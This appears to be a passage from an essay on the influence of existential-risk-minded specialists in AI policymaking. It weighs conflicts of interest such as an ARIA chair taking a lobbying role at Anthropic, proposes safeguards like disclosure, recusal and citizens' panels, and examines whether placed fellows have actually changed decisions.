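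In a revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that scholars of existential risk are deliberately gaining influence, citing the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's work with the British government. This answers a possible objection that scholars only offer ideas and elected politicians decide. Placing fellows in legislators' offices strengthens that answer.

The best reply to them is that an official can take extinction seriously without holding any of the disputed values. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone in Britain, the expected loss would be about 690,000 people alive now, more than three times the country's deaths from Covid-19 by early 2023. A voter who has never thought about the far future could want the government to spend heavily to prevent that. Concern for people living today can justify rules about reporting incidents or shutting down a runaway system.

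Values matter more when precautions require large sacrifices. Imagine that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but would also hold back medical treatments that could save a million lives a year. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save 8 million lives on average and lose 10 million, so it is a mistake if only they count. It is well worth it if we also count the trillions who might live later. A fellow who advises a senator on whether to support a pause has to take some position on how much future people count, perhaps without noticing, and Cremer and Kemp are right that the public should have a say in that.

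### An ARIA chair at Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chairs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. The MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

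In her House of Commons letter, Onwurah asked what protects ARIA's independence, what assessment officials had made before agreeing that Clifford could stay, and how they would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage by having the chair withdraw from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

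Her last question is the most important one. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, as the letter notes, and a project can affect Clifford's employer, Anthropic, without funding it, by helping a rival or supporting the case for regulation. If Clifford withdrew only from decisions that name Anthropic, he would still help shape these projects, but if he withdrew from all of them, he would miss much of the agency's business.

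### Which safeguards would help

The easiest improvement would be disclosure. Congress could require every office and agency to list the people working there who are paid by outsiders, with the source of the money and the subjects they work on. Reporters and opponents could then check whether a fellow's work matched a donor's interests. The list would need to name the original donors, because nearly half of Horizon's recorded funding came through two intermediaries and would otherwise appear under their names.

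Recusal, in which someone withdraws from a decision, works for a financial interest in a particular company. The fellow who joined Blumenthal's office from OpenAI could have stayed out of decisions that affected only OpenAI. Recusal does not work for a shared outlook, because a specialist who thinks that AI could end civilisation would have to withdraw from AI policy altogether, which is the work the office took her on to do.

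Having several funders protects a programme if one threatens to leave. It does less to widen the range of opinion, because the funders may share the same concerns. GovAI names three institutional funders for 2025, all known for supporting work on catastrophic risk. Public funding would address these problems more thoroughly. Zwetsloot says that fellowships are no long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts of its own. Until Congress pays for them, banning outside money would mostly leave AI policy to aides who also cover unrelated subjects such as railways.

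Citizens' panels address a different part of the problem. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, give them time with experts who disagree, and ask for their judgement. A panel would suit the choice between delaying AI to make it safer and getting new medicines sooner, which expertise cannot settle. It would be useless for assessing an amendment at an hour's notice, and whoever selects the experts can still bias the result. The British officials who showed their AI scenarios to the public ran a small version of this exercise.

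For Horizon's fellows, full disclosure and a gradual move to public salaries seem enough, because the senator can still ignore their advice. Clifford's position is harder to defend because he helps direct public spending while a company pays him to advance its interests. Giving up one of the two jobs would be simpler than making sure he keeps them separate.

### Have placed specialists changed a decision?

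Horizon publishes far more about its fellows' careers than about their effect on decisions. Its clearest early example is a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free Covid-19 tests and masks. The work was valuable and the office was short of staff, but the programme was unrelated to AI, and others had already decided to hand out the tests. Zwetsloot expected most of the fellowships' benefits to be "a little bit more nebulous and long-term".

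Buchanan's case is stronger evidence. Semafor called him one of the key architects of the chip controls, which changed what American companies could sell. But he was a senior White House official by then, and many people in Washington wanted to slow China's progress in AI for reasons unrelated to existential risk. The government might well have imposed the controls without him, perhaps with different technical limits.

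Markus Anderljung of GovAI worked on the same idea first as a framework and then as a rule. He led the 2023 paper on computing thresholds and later served as a vice-chair for the European code of practice. Many people worked on the code, so we can't infer from his role which sentences would have been different without him.

In nuclear policy, the American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* reports that several fellows contributed to bills such as the ADVANCE Act. One of them concluded that how fast Congress acts depends mainly on political capital, public feeling and the personal views of its members. A fellow can improve the wording of a bill that is already advancing, but will rarely be the reason Congress takes one up.

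Horizon could test its effect better than it has so far. Since most fellows get several offers, some offices must have wanted a fellow who went elsewhere. Over the next few years, researchers could compare these offices with those that got fellows on how many AI amendments each proposed, how precisely the amendments were worded and how many became law. The offices that missed out were just as interested in AI at the start, so a large difference between the groups would be much better evidence of Horizon's effect than a list of distinguished alumni.
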